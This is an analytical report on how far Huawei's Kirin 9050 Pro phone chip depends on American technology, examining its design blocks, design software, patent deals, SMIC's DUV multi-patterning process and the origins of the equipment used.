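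Arm is British, but it also develops technology in the United States, and US export controls apply to some of what it sells. In May 2019, after the Entity List decision, Arm told its staff to stop doing business with Huawei. That October, it said it could keep supplying HiSilicon because its v8 architecture and the next generation were of British origin. This conclusion covered the architecture, but not necessarily every finished core. PhoneArena explained Huawei's use of Cortex-A510 cores by noting that Arm had been working on them before the United States listed Huawei. That explanation is doubtful because export controls apply when technology changes hands, regardless of when its development began.

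Arm can also enforce an architecture licence in court, so a company that designs every circuit in a core may still have to defend its right to use the instruction set. Arm sued Qualcomm and Nuvia, a chip designer that Qualcomm had bought, alleging that Nuvia had breached its licence. Qualcomm won before a jury in December 2024, and a US judge dismissed the last remaining claim in September 2025, according to Qualcomm (2025).

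Huawei has published the names of the Kirin 9050 Pro's blocks, but the list it gave reporters in October does not mention an instruction set. The chip probably uses Arm's, because the TaiShan cores did and a change would have forced developers to rebuild existing apps or Huawei to translate them. Huawei would also have had good reason to advertise a switch to a Chinese instruction set. Using Arm's would mean that the CPU is not entirely Huawei's work, but it would not put an American part in the chip.

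### The four main blocks

*华为：麒麟2027芯片已准备就绪* (黄, 2026) reports that Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chip products, showed a detailed diagram of the chip at the October briefing. Besides the CPU, GPU, NPU and modem, the diagram shows a camera image processor, a task scheduler, an audio and video processor, a security processor and a "Lingxi micro-core". It adds some of the smaller blocks missing from Yu's list at the launch. But it only names the blocks, and a company can put its own brand on circuits it has licensed.

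The history of the blocks is better evidence. The table compares Huawei's last flagship chip from TSMC with its two most recent chips.

| Block | Kirin 9000 (2020) | Kirin 9030 (2025) | Kirin 9050 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Arm Cortex | Huawei TaiShan | Huawei Lingxi |
| GPU | Arm Mali | Huawei Maleoon 935 | Huawei Maleoon 955 |
| NPU | Huawei Da Vinci | Huawei Da Vinci | Huawei Da Vinci |
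| Modem | Huawei Balong | Huawei Balong | Huawei Balong |

**CPU.** Huawei calls the new CPU Lingxi, or LinxiCore in English. *Huawei представила Kirin 9050 Pro* (Jin, 2026) reports that it has nine cores, apparently the same number as the Kirin 9030. *华为麒麟9050 Pro芯片发布* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Huawei announced multithreading at the launch. This feature lets each core that supports it work on two streams of instructions at once. The phone cores that Arm sells do not normally have it, which supports Huawei's claim to have designed the CPU.

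Lingxi may be a new design or a new name for an improved TaiShan. Huawei says the CPU's top clock speed rose by 12.7%, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). If the comparison is with the Kirin 9030, which runs at up to 2.75 GHz, the new chip reaches about 3.1 GHz. Ahmad and Wagner reported in June that Huawei was testing a core at that speed as the next step after the 9030. This suggests that Lingxi continues the TaiShan line.

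The Kirin 9030 is also the best evidence that HiSilicon can improve a core on its own. Its middle cores did 17% more integer work per clock cycle than those in the 9020, and its small cores did 14% more. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that Huawei had reworked the design, because a better manufacturing process can make a core smaller or let it run at a higher clock speed but does not change how much work it does per cycle. The largest core did about as much work per cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2 from 2021, so Huawei's designs are competent but several years behind the best.

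**GPU.** In the Kirin 9030, Huawei raised the number of graphics compute units from four to six and added hardware for ray tracing, which calculates how light moves through a scene. It also made each unit about 28% smaller in area. Huawei says it doubled the computing units and the cache for the Kirin 9050 Pro (Agarwal, *Mobile Processor Targets AI-Heavy Workloads*).

A commentary published the day after the launch put this GPU's speed gain at 142%, while Huawei's account in November put it at 40%. The first figure most likely compares the chip with the Kirin 9020 in the previous tri-fold phone, and the second with the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner found the 9030's GPU 70% to 79% faster than the 9020's in two tests, so a further 40% gain would make the new GPU roughly 140% to 150% faster than the 9020's. These figures are consistent with Huawei having enlarged its GPU step by step since it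 stopped using Arm's.

**NPU.** Huawei was using its Da Vinci architecture in phone chips before it lost TSMC as a manufacturer, and also uses it in its Ascend data-centre chips. The Kirin 9030 had one larger and two smaller NPU cores, and the layout of both types had changed considerably since the 9020. Huawei says the Kirin 9050 Pro's NPU has 140% more computing power and can run the company's 30-billion-parameter Pangu language model on the phone. Huawei has been designing the NPU and the modem longer than the other two blocks.

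A die photograph shows least about the modem, because much of the work in a modem goes into signal-processing methods and software. Huawei's claim is still plausible, since the company builds mobile networks, contributed heavily to the 5G standard and has sold Balong modems for more than a decade.

Photographs are also limited evidence about the other blocks. They show each block's size and position, but two companies can lay out the same Arm core in quite different shapes. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that Geekerwan, a Chinese hardware reviewer, has since opened a Kirin 9050 Pro and found a design that resembles AMD's stacked processors. The resemblance is in how the dies fit together, and does not mean that Huawei used AMD's circuits.

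Some Chinese commentators claimed much more than Yu did. *麒麟9050Pro正式发布，意味着什么？* (前HR随笔, 2026) argued that Huawei's willingness to present the chip in public showed that China now controlled the whole chain, from design to materials and equipment. That does not follow, because Huawei presented the names of the chip's blocks and some performance figures, and US officials could not use either to identify which suppliers to restrict.

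### How design software turns code into a chip

Nobody could draw billions of transistors by hand, so a company that says it designed a chip may still have used another company's software to do it. Chip design has roughly six steps, and engineers go back and forth between them many times.

1. Engineers describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog. The description sets out what each part should store and calculate at every tick of the clock.
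2. Simulation software runs test programs on this description to find mistakes before anyone pays for manufacturing.
3. Synthesis software translates the description into logic gates. It picks them from the foundry's library of small ready-made circuits, called standard cells.
4. Placement and routing software decides where each cell goes and draws the wires between them. In the Kirin 9030, the wires run through 14 layers of metal.
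5. Timing software checks whether every signal arrives before the next tick.
6. Verification software checks the layout against the foundry's rules for widths and spacing and confirms that it still matches the intended circuit.

The timing check shows why the software has to be accurate. A signal leaves one storage element, passes through gates and wires, and must reach the next storage element slightly before the clock ticks again:

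start delay + gate delay + wire delay + setup time ≤ 1 ÷ clock frequency

At 2.75 GHz, one clock cycle lasts about 364 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If a signal takes 380 picoseconds to travel along a path, the engineers must shorten the path or run that part of the chip more slowly. Overestimating delays makes the chip slower than it could be, while underestimating them can let a design that does not work pass the software's checks.

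These calculations depend on data from the foundry. SMIC's N+3 process, for example, packs cells so closely that neighbours affect each other's electrical behaviour. As Ahmad and Wagner explain, SMIC has to describe this effect accurately in its process design kit, the set of files that defines for the software what the factory can make. A Chinese company that wants to replace an American tool therefore needs the foundry's help as well as good programmers.

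### Losing the American tools

The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German company Siemens dominate the market for this software. But Siemens's chip design business grew out of Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company it bought in 2017. Mentor's Calibre program is a standard tool for the last of the six steps.

Because Huawei is on the Entity List, it cannot buy these companies' tools without a US licence. It might have kept using copies it already had, but software licences usually expire, and old copies do not come with updates, technical support or files for manufacturing processes that SMIC developed later. Losing one tool can disrupt the rest of the work, because each program has to read the previous one's output.

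The United States has restricted other Chinese companies less consistently. The 2022 rule covered software for the most advanced chips, those with a newer type of transistor than SMIC uses in the Kirin 9030. In late May 2025 the US government imposed much broader restrictions on sales of design software to China. It dropped them within two months under a trade deal with China that also involved rare earths, metals for which many industries depend on Chinese suppliers.

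Ahmad and Wagner say the reversal did not help Huawei, which still could not get the tools because of its own listing. The episode probably showed other Chinese chip designers that they could lose the same software at short notice. That gives them a reason to pay for Chinese tools even when the American ones are better.

### The Chinese replacements

In early 2023 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the company and its Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14 nm and larger processes and would finish testing them that year. His claim did not cover the 7 nm class, but the 7 nm-class Kirin 9000S went on sale that August, and Huawei must have finished most of its design well before then.

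Ahmad and Wagner take the Kirin 9000S and its successors as clear evidence that Huawei already had Chinese tools and a working design process. Huawei probably had some Chinese tools, but the chips show only that it had enough software to finish them, and that software could have included older American programs.

China also has commercial suppliers of chip-design software, of which Empyrean (华大九天) is the best known. After the September launch, brokers' reports named Empyrean among the companies likely to benefit from LogicFolding, according to 中财网's *麒麟9050Pro发布 逻辑折叠技术开启芯片新纪元* (2026). These share recommendations are not evidence that HiSilicon used Empyrean's software for this chip.

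Ordinary design software does not handle splitting a block of gates between two stacked dies, because most programs are written for blocks that lie on one plane. For Huawei's stacked designs, the software also has to assign each gate to a die, place the connections between the dies and check the timing of signals that cross between them. Huawei says the new chips have more than 5 million of these signal connections.

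Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for this kind of layout. Ahmad and Wagner described the announcement as recent in June 2026, three months before the phone went on sale. HiSilicon must already have finished designing the Kirin 9050 Pro by then, so it probably didn't use the published version of the prototype. The researchers may have shared earlier versions with Huawei, but a prototype for one task is far from a replacement for everything Synopsys or Cadence sells.

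The software used to design the Kirin 9050 Pro itself is unknown. Synopsys and Cadence released their main products for designing stacked chips in 2020 and 2021, after the United States had listed Huawei, so a copy left over from before the listing would not have included them. HiSilicon therefore probably wrote or adapted the software that divides the circuits between the chip's two stacked dies. It could still have used old American programs for more ordinary steps, such as simulation or the final layout check.

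A claim that Huawei designed the chip without any American software is thus plausible but unproven. Huawei could strengthen it by naming the tools.

### The patent agreement with Qualcomm

In October 2026, Huawei (2026) announced a multi-year patent cross-licensing agreement with Qualcomm. Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* reported that Qualcomm would also buy some of Huawei's US patents in computing, AI, networking and other fields, and that the transaction still needed regulatory approval.

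The same day, Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026) reported that Qualcomm had agreed to license the patents behind LogicFolding, Huawei's stacking technique, and called this a win for Huawei. But the Huawei spokesperson cited in the report said the agreement covered 5G devices, AI services, networks and optical links placed in or near a chip's package, and did not mention LogicFolding in that list.

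Qualcomm said in a supplementary statement on its website on 6 October that reports linking the agreement to LogicFolding were untrue. It also denied reports that it would pay Huawei more under the licence than it would receive, and said the terms were confidential. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, still repeated Bloomberg's version the next day.

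Qualcomm knows what it signed, so its denial deserves more weight than Bloomberg's report. But it also had a motive to play down the link, since an American company that appears to need Chinese chip technology can expect questions in Washington. The contract is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a broad licence includes patents relevant to stacking. Still, the agreement does not prove that Qualcomm wants to use LogicFolding.

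Even if Bloomberg was right, the patent licence would not make Huawei dependent on the United States, because it would allow Qualcomm to use Huawei's patented invention. It would not add any American part, circuit or program to the Kirin, and Huawei could keep making the chip if Qualcomm cancelled the agreement.

Huawei's patent licence from Qualcomm matters more for a strict reading of "US-free". Huawei first paid Qualcomm for a licence in 2001, according to TechSpot's *Qualcomm signs its first 5G patent deal with Huawei*. Qualcomm holds many patents on inventions that the mobile standards require, so a company can design its own modem and still need a licence. Without one, Huawei would risk lawsuits and sales bans in countries where Qualcomm holds patents. Other phone makers share this commercial risk, which differs from an export control because Huawei can make its modem without Qualcomm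 supplying anything. But if "no American technology" also means no inventions patented by Americans, the Kirin 9050 Pro almost certainly fails the test, as would practically any other 5G phone chip.

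## Where the chip is made, and on whose machines

SMIC probably made the Kirin 9050 Pro's silicon in China, probably with American machines. But the evidence for American machines comes from an earlier Huawei chip, and nobody appears to have published a list of the machines used to make this one.

### What "made in China" covers

In April 2025 the China Semiconductor Industry Association advised importers that, for customs purposes, a chip comes from the country where a factory processed the wafer. By that test, a chip that SMIC makes in Shanghai counts as Chinese even if every machine used to make it is Dutch or American.

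The factory's location therefore doesn't show where its equipment and materials come from. The machines and their spare parts may be foreign. The factory also needs materials such as blank wafers, gases and photoresist, a light-sensitive coating whose advanced grades are made mostly by Japanese companies. Even machines from American companies may be built outside the US. Applied Materials builds some of its equipment in Singapore, and Lam Research builds some in Malaysia.

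Good but unofficial evidence suggests that SMIC made both dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro, the logic die on its N+3 process and the other on N+2. Kurnal Insights, a firm that photographs chips, published pictures of the dies on 30 September 2026, and an analyst who posts as Taog_1575 concluded this from them, according to 凤凰网科技. Bùi gives the same two processes in an account of Geekerwan's teardown, for which a laboratory sliced the chip open, and adds that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed them.

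A photograph can help tell the two processes apart because the same circuit takes up a different area on each. Ahmad and Wagner found that a 128-kibibyte block of cache memory covers 0.0477 square millimetres in the Kirin 9020, made on N+2, and 0.0392 in the Kirin 9030, made on N+3.

This identifies the process but not the factory. SMIC does its most advanced production in two Shanghai factories, SN1 and SN2, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), a survey of the Chinese chip industry. Huawei is also setting up its own factories in Shenzhen, and SMIC is licensing both processes to another Chinese foundry. The Shanghai factories are the most likely source, but all the candidates are in China.

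### How SMIC prints fine lines without EUV

Chipmakers describe fine patterns by their pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The smallest pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It is 1.35 in the best DUV machines, called immersion machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The factor k₁ reflects how well the factory controls the rest of the process. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and about 0.28 is realistic in production. With a k₁ of 0.28 and 193 nm light, the smallest pitch is about 80 nm.

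The Kirin 9030 has several layers of wiring with a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, which a DUV machine can print in one exposure. But its lowest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, and its fins, the thin upright walls of silicon that form its transistors, are about 32 nm apart.

To get from 80 nm to 32 nm, SMIC uses thin films to form lines closer together than light can print them. In self-aligned double patterning, the factory first prints a set of temporary lines. It covers them with an even film and etches straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each line. It then removes the temporary lines. Each one leaves behind two narrow walls of film, called spacers, so there are twice as many lines at half the pitch. The factory etches this pattern into the material below.

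Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the procedure, with the first set of spacers serving as the temporary lines for a second set. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC makes the fins of the Kirin 9030 this way, starting from printed lines with a pitch of 128 nm. The widths in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not measurements:

1. The DUV machine prints temporary lines 40 nm wide, with a pitch of 128 nm.
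2. The factory leaves a 24 nm film on both sides of each line and removes the line. The centres of the two spacers are 40 + 24 = 64 nm apart, so the pitch is now 64 nm.
3. It leaves an 8 nm film on both sides of each 24 nm spacer and removes the spacer. The new lines are 24 + 8 = 32 nm apart.

The finest pattern any machine prints in this process is the original 128 nm one, which is well within DUV's capability. The thickness of the films sets the final spacing.

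The 128 nm figure is an inference. The fin spacings in the processor cores would also fit a more complicated starting pattern with two pitches, 120 and 110 nm. Ahmad and Wagner chose 128 nm because it also explains the fins in the memory cells, and a factory would normally use one grid for the whole die.

### What the extra steps cost

Small errors carry through to the finished pattern. If the first temporary lines come out 42 nm wide instead of 40, the final spacings, which should all be 32 nm, become 34, 32, 30 and 32 nm, repeating every 128 nm. Ahmad and Wagner saw signs of such repetition in the lowest wires, whose widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm.

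Spacers also form along temporary lines in places where the design calls for none. The factory has to remove these unwanted pieces with more exposures, each using another mask, the plate that carries the pattern. Each exposure must be aligned accurately enough to avoid affecting the features that should remain. In the example above, only 24 nm separates one finished line from the next.

The losses add up because a die has to survive every step. If each of 40 extra steps ruined just 0.5% of the dies, only about 82% would get through all of them. SMIC does not appear to publish its yield, the share of dies that work, so these numbers are invented. American Affairs describes SMIC's yields as often low and inconsistent because the company pushes its DUV machines beyond their intended use.

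The extra steps take time and money as well. A layer that needs two exposures takes up a lithography machine for about twice as long, so the factory must own more machines or make fewer wafers. The factory also needs more equipment to deposit the films, etch them and check the result.

In January 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted that SMIC could not make chips this way in commercially meaningful volume. "The yield is going to kill you," he told Bloomberg (Koc and Hawkins, 2024, *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*). SMIC has since used an even finer process to make chips for flagship phones, so his prediction was too pessimistic, at least for phones. Huawei can tolerate yields that would drive away other customers because it can charge a lot for these phones and has no better foundry to go to.

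Phone chips are also fairly small, so each is less likely than a large chip to contain a random defect. With half a defect per square centimetre, a simple model predicts that about 50% of chips will work at 140 square millimetres, the size of the Kirin 9030, but only 5% at 600. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) calls N+3 good enough for a production-quality phone chip but expects low yields on large chips for data centres.

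### What the Kirin 9030 shows about N+3

The most detailed public measurements of N+3 come from the Kirin 9030, which Ahmad and Wagner compared with the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. The table gives their results in nanometres, but some of the N+2 and N6 figures are approximate because Ahmad and Wagner reported them as percentage changes.

| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
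|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between transistor gates | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Pitch of the lowest wires (M0) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Pitch of the second wiring layer (M1) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Pitch of the third wiring layer (M2) | 42 | 40 | 40 |

On N+3, the lowest wires need quadruple patterning, while double patterning is enough for the next two layers. TSMC's N6 doesn't need quadruple patterning for any of its wires. It also uses EUV for several layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*.

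SMIC's N+3 nevertheless fits slightly more transistors into the same area than N6. Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) for N+3 and 107.7 for N6, based on the areas of two common circuits, a simple logic gate and a storage element, weighted 60 to 40. Both processes space their gates 57 nm apart, so the whole difference comes from the height of the cells, which is 228 nm for N+3 and 240 nm for N6.

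The same calculation gives about 93 MTr/mm² for N+2, if its cells are otherwise alike. Bùi therefore seems to overrate N+2 in describing it as roughly equal to TSMC's N6.

SMIC made its cells shorter partly by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor. On N6, the contact sits to one side and takes up extra room. Both processes use only two fins for each transistor, which saves space but reduces drive current.

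The overall density of SMIC's N+3 process is 38% below that of the densest cells in Intel's much newer 18A, even though SMIC's lowest wires are closer together. Their pitch is 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in a recent laptop processor made on 18A. This difference in pitch has attracted more attention than it deserves, because these wires only connect transistors inside a cell. Intel can space its wires farther apart because it delivers power from the back of the chip, leaving more room at the front for signals.

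In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights similarly described the Kirin 9030's process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that remains well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. People in the industry had previously disagreed over whether the chip was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap that would settle the question.

A later study, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, reconstructs how SMIC built the chip layer by layer. It covers the spacing of the fins, gates and wires, the size of the vertical connections, and the full set of lithography masks, with the patterning method used for each layer. TechInsights sells the detailed figures to subscribers. The mask set is good evidence of how many exposures SMIC needs, and so of its costs, but it doesn't identify which company built the lithography machine.

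SMIC has some room left to shrink the process. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor, which they call N+4, could reach 137.8 MTr/mm², about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020. They expect this step to be harder and more expensive than the one from N+2 to N+3, because SMIC would probably need quadruple patterning for the third wiring layer too, and perhaps for the second.

### The machines and their makers

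The table lists the main types of machine needed to make a stacked chip like the Kirin 9050 Pro, and who is active in each field. It does not show who supplied the machines for this chip.

| Machine | What it does | Main foreign makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the pattern onto the wafer | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | SMEE, Yuliangsheng, Aishengna |
| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the material | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura |
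| Deposition | Adds thin films | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, Piotech |
| Inspection | Measures the pattern and finds defects | KLA (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Skyverse |
| Bonding | Joins dies or wafers | EV Group (Austria), Besi (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Piotech |

SMIC used ASML lithography machines to make Huawei's 2023 chip, according to Koc and Hawkins, and American Affairs reports that SMIC still relies on them for its 7 nm-class production. ASML is Dutch, but its machines' lenses come from Zeiss in Germany, and many of their light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns. ASML also makes some modules in Connecticut. A chip that SMIC printed on an ASML machine has therefore probably depended on American engineering, even if no machine in the factory carried an American brand.

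China now has its own immersion DUV machines, but very few. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun making them with teams from two older developers, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By comparison, ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. By the end of July, Aishengna had delivered its first five, which were being tested in factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

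The Financial Times reported a higher figure in September, with Yuliangsheng due to produce 12 machines by the end of the year. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) noted that the two reports attribute production to different companies, so the figures may not cover the same machines.

The Chinese machines came too late for the Kirin 9050 Pro. A wafer takes months to pass through a factory, and the phone that uses the chip went on sale on 12 September. The Financial Times reported that month that SMIC and Huawei were both testing Yuliangsheng's machine, Huawei on its own production lines, but only on less complex chips.

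Some of the Chinese prototypes also need foreign lenses and light sources, and Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells such optics only to ASML, and the newspaper's sources thought the lenses might have come through China's second-hand market.

Huawei's investment arm, Habo, has tried to close these gaps by investing in a Chinese lens maker and RSLaser, a Beijing company that develops DUV light sources. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan describing Huawei as having "a project management role" in the whole effort. Yuliangsheng grew out of SiCarrier, an equipment maker that Reuters calls Huawei-backed, though Huawei denies any affiliation with it.

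SMIC avoids EUV by using spacers, which are made by depositing a film and then etching it, so it relies more heavily on deposition and etching machines. The export controls on ASML's best machines thus pushed SMIC towards a method that needs more of the equipment in which American companies are strongest.

SMIC reportedly made Huawei's 2023 chip using American machines from Applied Materials and Lam. Some of the people who spoke to Koc and Hawkins said SMIC had acquired the machines before the United States banned such sales in October 2022. At the time, AMEC's and Naura's products were less comprehensive and less sophisticated than the American ones.

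Chinese equipment makers have advanced since then. American Affairs reported in 2026 that they had developed etching and deposition machines that work well with multi-patterning, and that SMIC was expanding some of its lines with Chinese and Japanese equipment. This does not show that SMIC has removed the American machines it already had. Tom's Hardware also noted that three of the equipment makers, Naura, AMEC and Piotech, had record revenues in 2025, but this is weak evidence about which machines are used for N+3, since most Chinese factories make much simpler chips.

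Chip factories inspect wafers throughout production, because an error found only at the end has already ruined several weeks of work. Multi-patterning requires more of these checks. The leading supplier of inspection equipment is KLA, a Californian company.

David Chuang, an analyst at Isaiah Research, told Fortune (2025) that China did not yet have an alternative to KLA's machines and that Chinese foundries "will do anything" to get them. KLA's sales in China were largely holding up, while other American equipment makers were warning of declines. American Affairs is more optimistic, listing measuring equipment among the types that Chinese companies have developed for multi-patterning. Both may be right, because a factory uses many kinds of inspection machine and a Chinese company can match one kind without matching the others.

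Koc and Hawkins do not mention KLA in connection with Huawei's 2023 chip. KLA's position in the market makes it very likely that SMIC had KLA machines, but this is an inference, not a report about the factory.

The Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies are joined directly by copper contacts, so making it requires a kind of bonding machine that last year's Kirin did not need. The factory has to polish both surfaces almost perfectly flat, align them and press them together. No public report appears to identify the equipment or the company that did the work.

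Huawei probably depends least on the United States for wafer bonding. The main foreign makers of bonding machines are European and Japanese, and YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, has been joining wafers by a similar method for years. American companies still matter for preparing the wafers, as Applied Materials is a leading supplier of polishing machines.

### The Chinese EUV project

No Chinese EUV machine was used to make the Kirin 9050 Pro, though one would remove much of the need for multi-patterning. Richard Yu told foreign journalists in October 2026 that such machines were in development (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026), but he gave no date for the first one. He also acknowledged that China still relied on DUV (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture*, 2026).

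Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from a Reuters investigation of December 2025. According to a summary in Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype early that year that filled almost an entire factory floor. The team used parts from older ASML machines. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025).

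Some of the former ASML employees reportedly worked under false names. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* reports that the recruits included Lin Nan, who had led ASML's work on light sources. American Affairs cites the Reuters investigation as an example of coverage that is not fully reliable. Yu's remarks confirm that a Chinese EUV effort exists, but not the details of the prototype or the dates. In July 2026 Reuters still described the machine as years away from production.

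### The case that the chip depends on American machines

People who say the Kirin 9050 Pro depends on American machines are relying on a chain of four claims:

1. SMIC made the chip's dies on N+2 and N+3.
2. SMIC's production on these processes has used American machines.
3. SMIC had not replaced all of those machines by the time it made this chip.
4. The machines cannot keep running for long without American parts or servicing.

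The first three claims are enough to show that SMIC used American machines to make the chip. The fourth is needed only for the stronger conclusion that the United States could stop production by withholding its help.

The claim about SMIC's processes is very probably true. It is the only claim based on evidence from the Kirin 9050 Pro itself. The teardown and the die photographs both support it, and Huawei has had no other known source of new flagship phone chips since 2023.

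The evidence that SMIC used American machines concerns the Kirin 9000S, a chip from 2023. Its sources are unnamed, and neither SMIC nor Huawei responded to Bloomberg's questions. It is still credible because Applied Materials and Lam were leading suppliers and faced far fewer restrictions on sales to Chinese foundries when SMIC was building up its 7 nm production. The 9000S was made with SMIC's N+2 process, so the evidence applies most directly to the new chip's N+2 die and less directly to its N+3 die.

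Whether SMIC has since replaced the machines can only be inferred. Foundries avoid swapping equipment on a process that works, because a new machine behaves slightly differently and engineers have to adjust and test the process again. SMIC also had more demand than it could meet, so it had reason to keep every suitable machine running and use Chinese ones for expansion. The American Affairs article forecasts that new Chinese factories will be able to work with 50% Chinese equipment by 2028, even without government support. If new factories have not yet reached that share, it would be surprising for an older line to have no American machines.

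SMIC very probably used at least some American machines to make the Kirin 9050 Pro. Nobody appears to have reported a separate N+3 line with only Chinese, Japanese and Dutch equipment, and the American inspection machines would have been hard to replace. SMIC could still have set up such a line for Huawei, which would have a strong motive to pay for one and whose secrecy would make it hard to detect.

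### Machines that are already installed

The best argument that the United States doesn't control production is that machines keep working after the seller has left. American engineers stopped servicing some equipment in China after the October 2022 US export rules. SMIC has since made the Kirin 9000S and three more flagship Kirin chips, and has introduced its N+3 process. If its American machines needed regular service from American engineers, production should have suffered by now.

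YMTC shows even more clearly that a large Chinese factory can survive a cutoff for several years. According to American Affairs, it has had no American equipment or servicing since 2022 and is still in business. Its experience does not fully apply to SMIC, because YMTC makes memory, which is somewhat easier to make than logic chips such as the Kirin, according to the same article.

The machines wear out. The plasma inside an etching machine slowly eats away the parts around the wafer, so factories replace them regularly. The gas chamber in a DUV machine's laser needs replacing after billions of pulses. A factory can stockpile such parts, take them from idle machines or have Chinese workshops copy them. The Zeiss lenses in Yuliangsheng's machines suggest that even very specialised components can reach China through middlemen.

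Simple metal and ceramic parts are probably the easiest to copy. Optics, lasers and software are harder, and ASML's machines contain all three. SMIC was in a better position with its Dutch and Japanese machines than with its American ones, because Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China when Koc and Hawkins wrote in March 2024. ASML had told only its American employees to stop. SMIC's record since 2022 therefore shows that it can manage without American engineers, but doesn't show whether it could manage without Dutch ones.

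According to Sterling, Chinese foundries may accept a weaker domestic lithography machine because the United States could later block the sale or servicing of foreign ones. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, said that for Chinese customers "it may be this or nothing".

American officials also still expect a cutoff to hurt Chinese chipmakers. In April 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly told Lam, Applied Materials and KLA to stop shipping tools and materials to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, which was trying to make 7 nm chips. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) cites Reuters for this. New factories are more vulnerable to a cutoff than old ones because they still have to buy most of their machines.

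If SMIC lost all American parts and servicing, output on its existing lines would probably fall gradually, and production of the Kirin 9050 Pro would be unlikely to stop within weeks. Losing ASML's servicing would be more serious, because the few Chinese lithography machines that existed in late 2026 were not ready to replace ASML's.

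## How the stacked chip works and how well it performs

The Kirin 9050 Pro is a phone processor built on two layers of silicon, joined by about 50 million copper contacts. It is clearly faster and more efficient than the previous year's Kirin 9030 Pro. But much of the gain comes from using more silicon, and an Apple phone chip from 2023 still has a faster CPU core.

### The Tau scaling law

Huawei presented the idea behind the chip in May 2026 at the IEEE International Symposium on Circuits and Systems. For decades chipmakers had improved processors mainly by shrinking transistors. Huawei's He Tingbo said this approach had "plateaued for us six years ago", according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026).

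She proposed measuring progress in time instead of size. Smaller transistors were useful largely because they made signals arrive sooner, so a company that cannot shrink its transistors can try to shorten the signals' journeys. Huawei calls this the Tau scaling law, after the Greek letter that engineers use for the time constant of a circuit:

τ = R × C

R is the resistance of a wire and C is its capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the wire's voltage. Both grow with length, so doubling the length of a plain wire roughly quadruples its delay, and shortening it by 20% cuts the delay by about 36%. Chip designers break up long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, which make the delay grow more slowly with length but use power.

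The paper that accompanied the talk, He's *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), applies the same idea to transistors, circuits, whole chips and systems of many chips. It also gives a rule for each new generation:

next τ = current τ ÷ α

The factor α is about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 a year for AI systems. The rule works more like a target than a law, because Huawei took its values of α from its own products, and they differ between products. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, by contrast described a whole industry.

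Huawei's planned clock speeds fall well short of that target. They rise from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029, or 29% in three years, whereas an α of 1.3 implies about that much in one year. Faster memory, software and other changes would have to supply the rest. Ahmad and Wagner note that other companies already do this kind of work, called system-technology co-optimization, in which they design the circuits, the manufacturing process and the package together.

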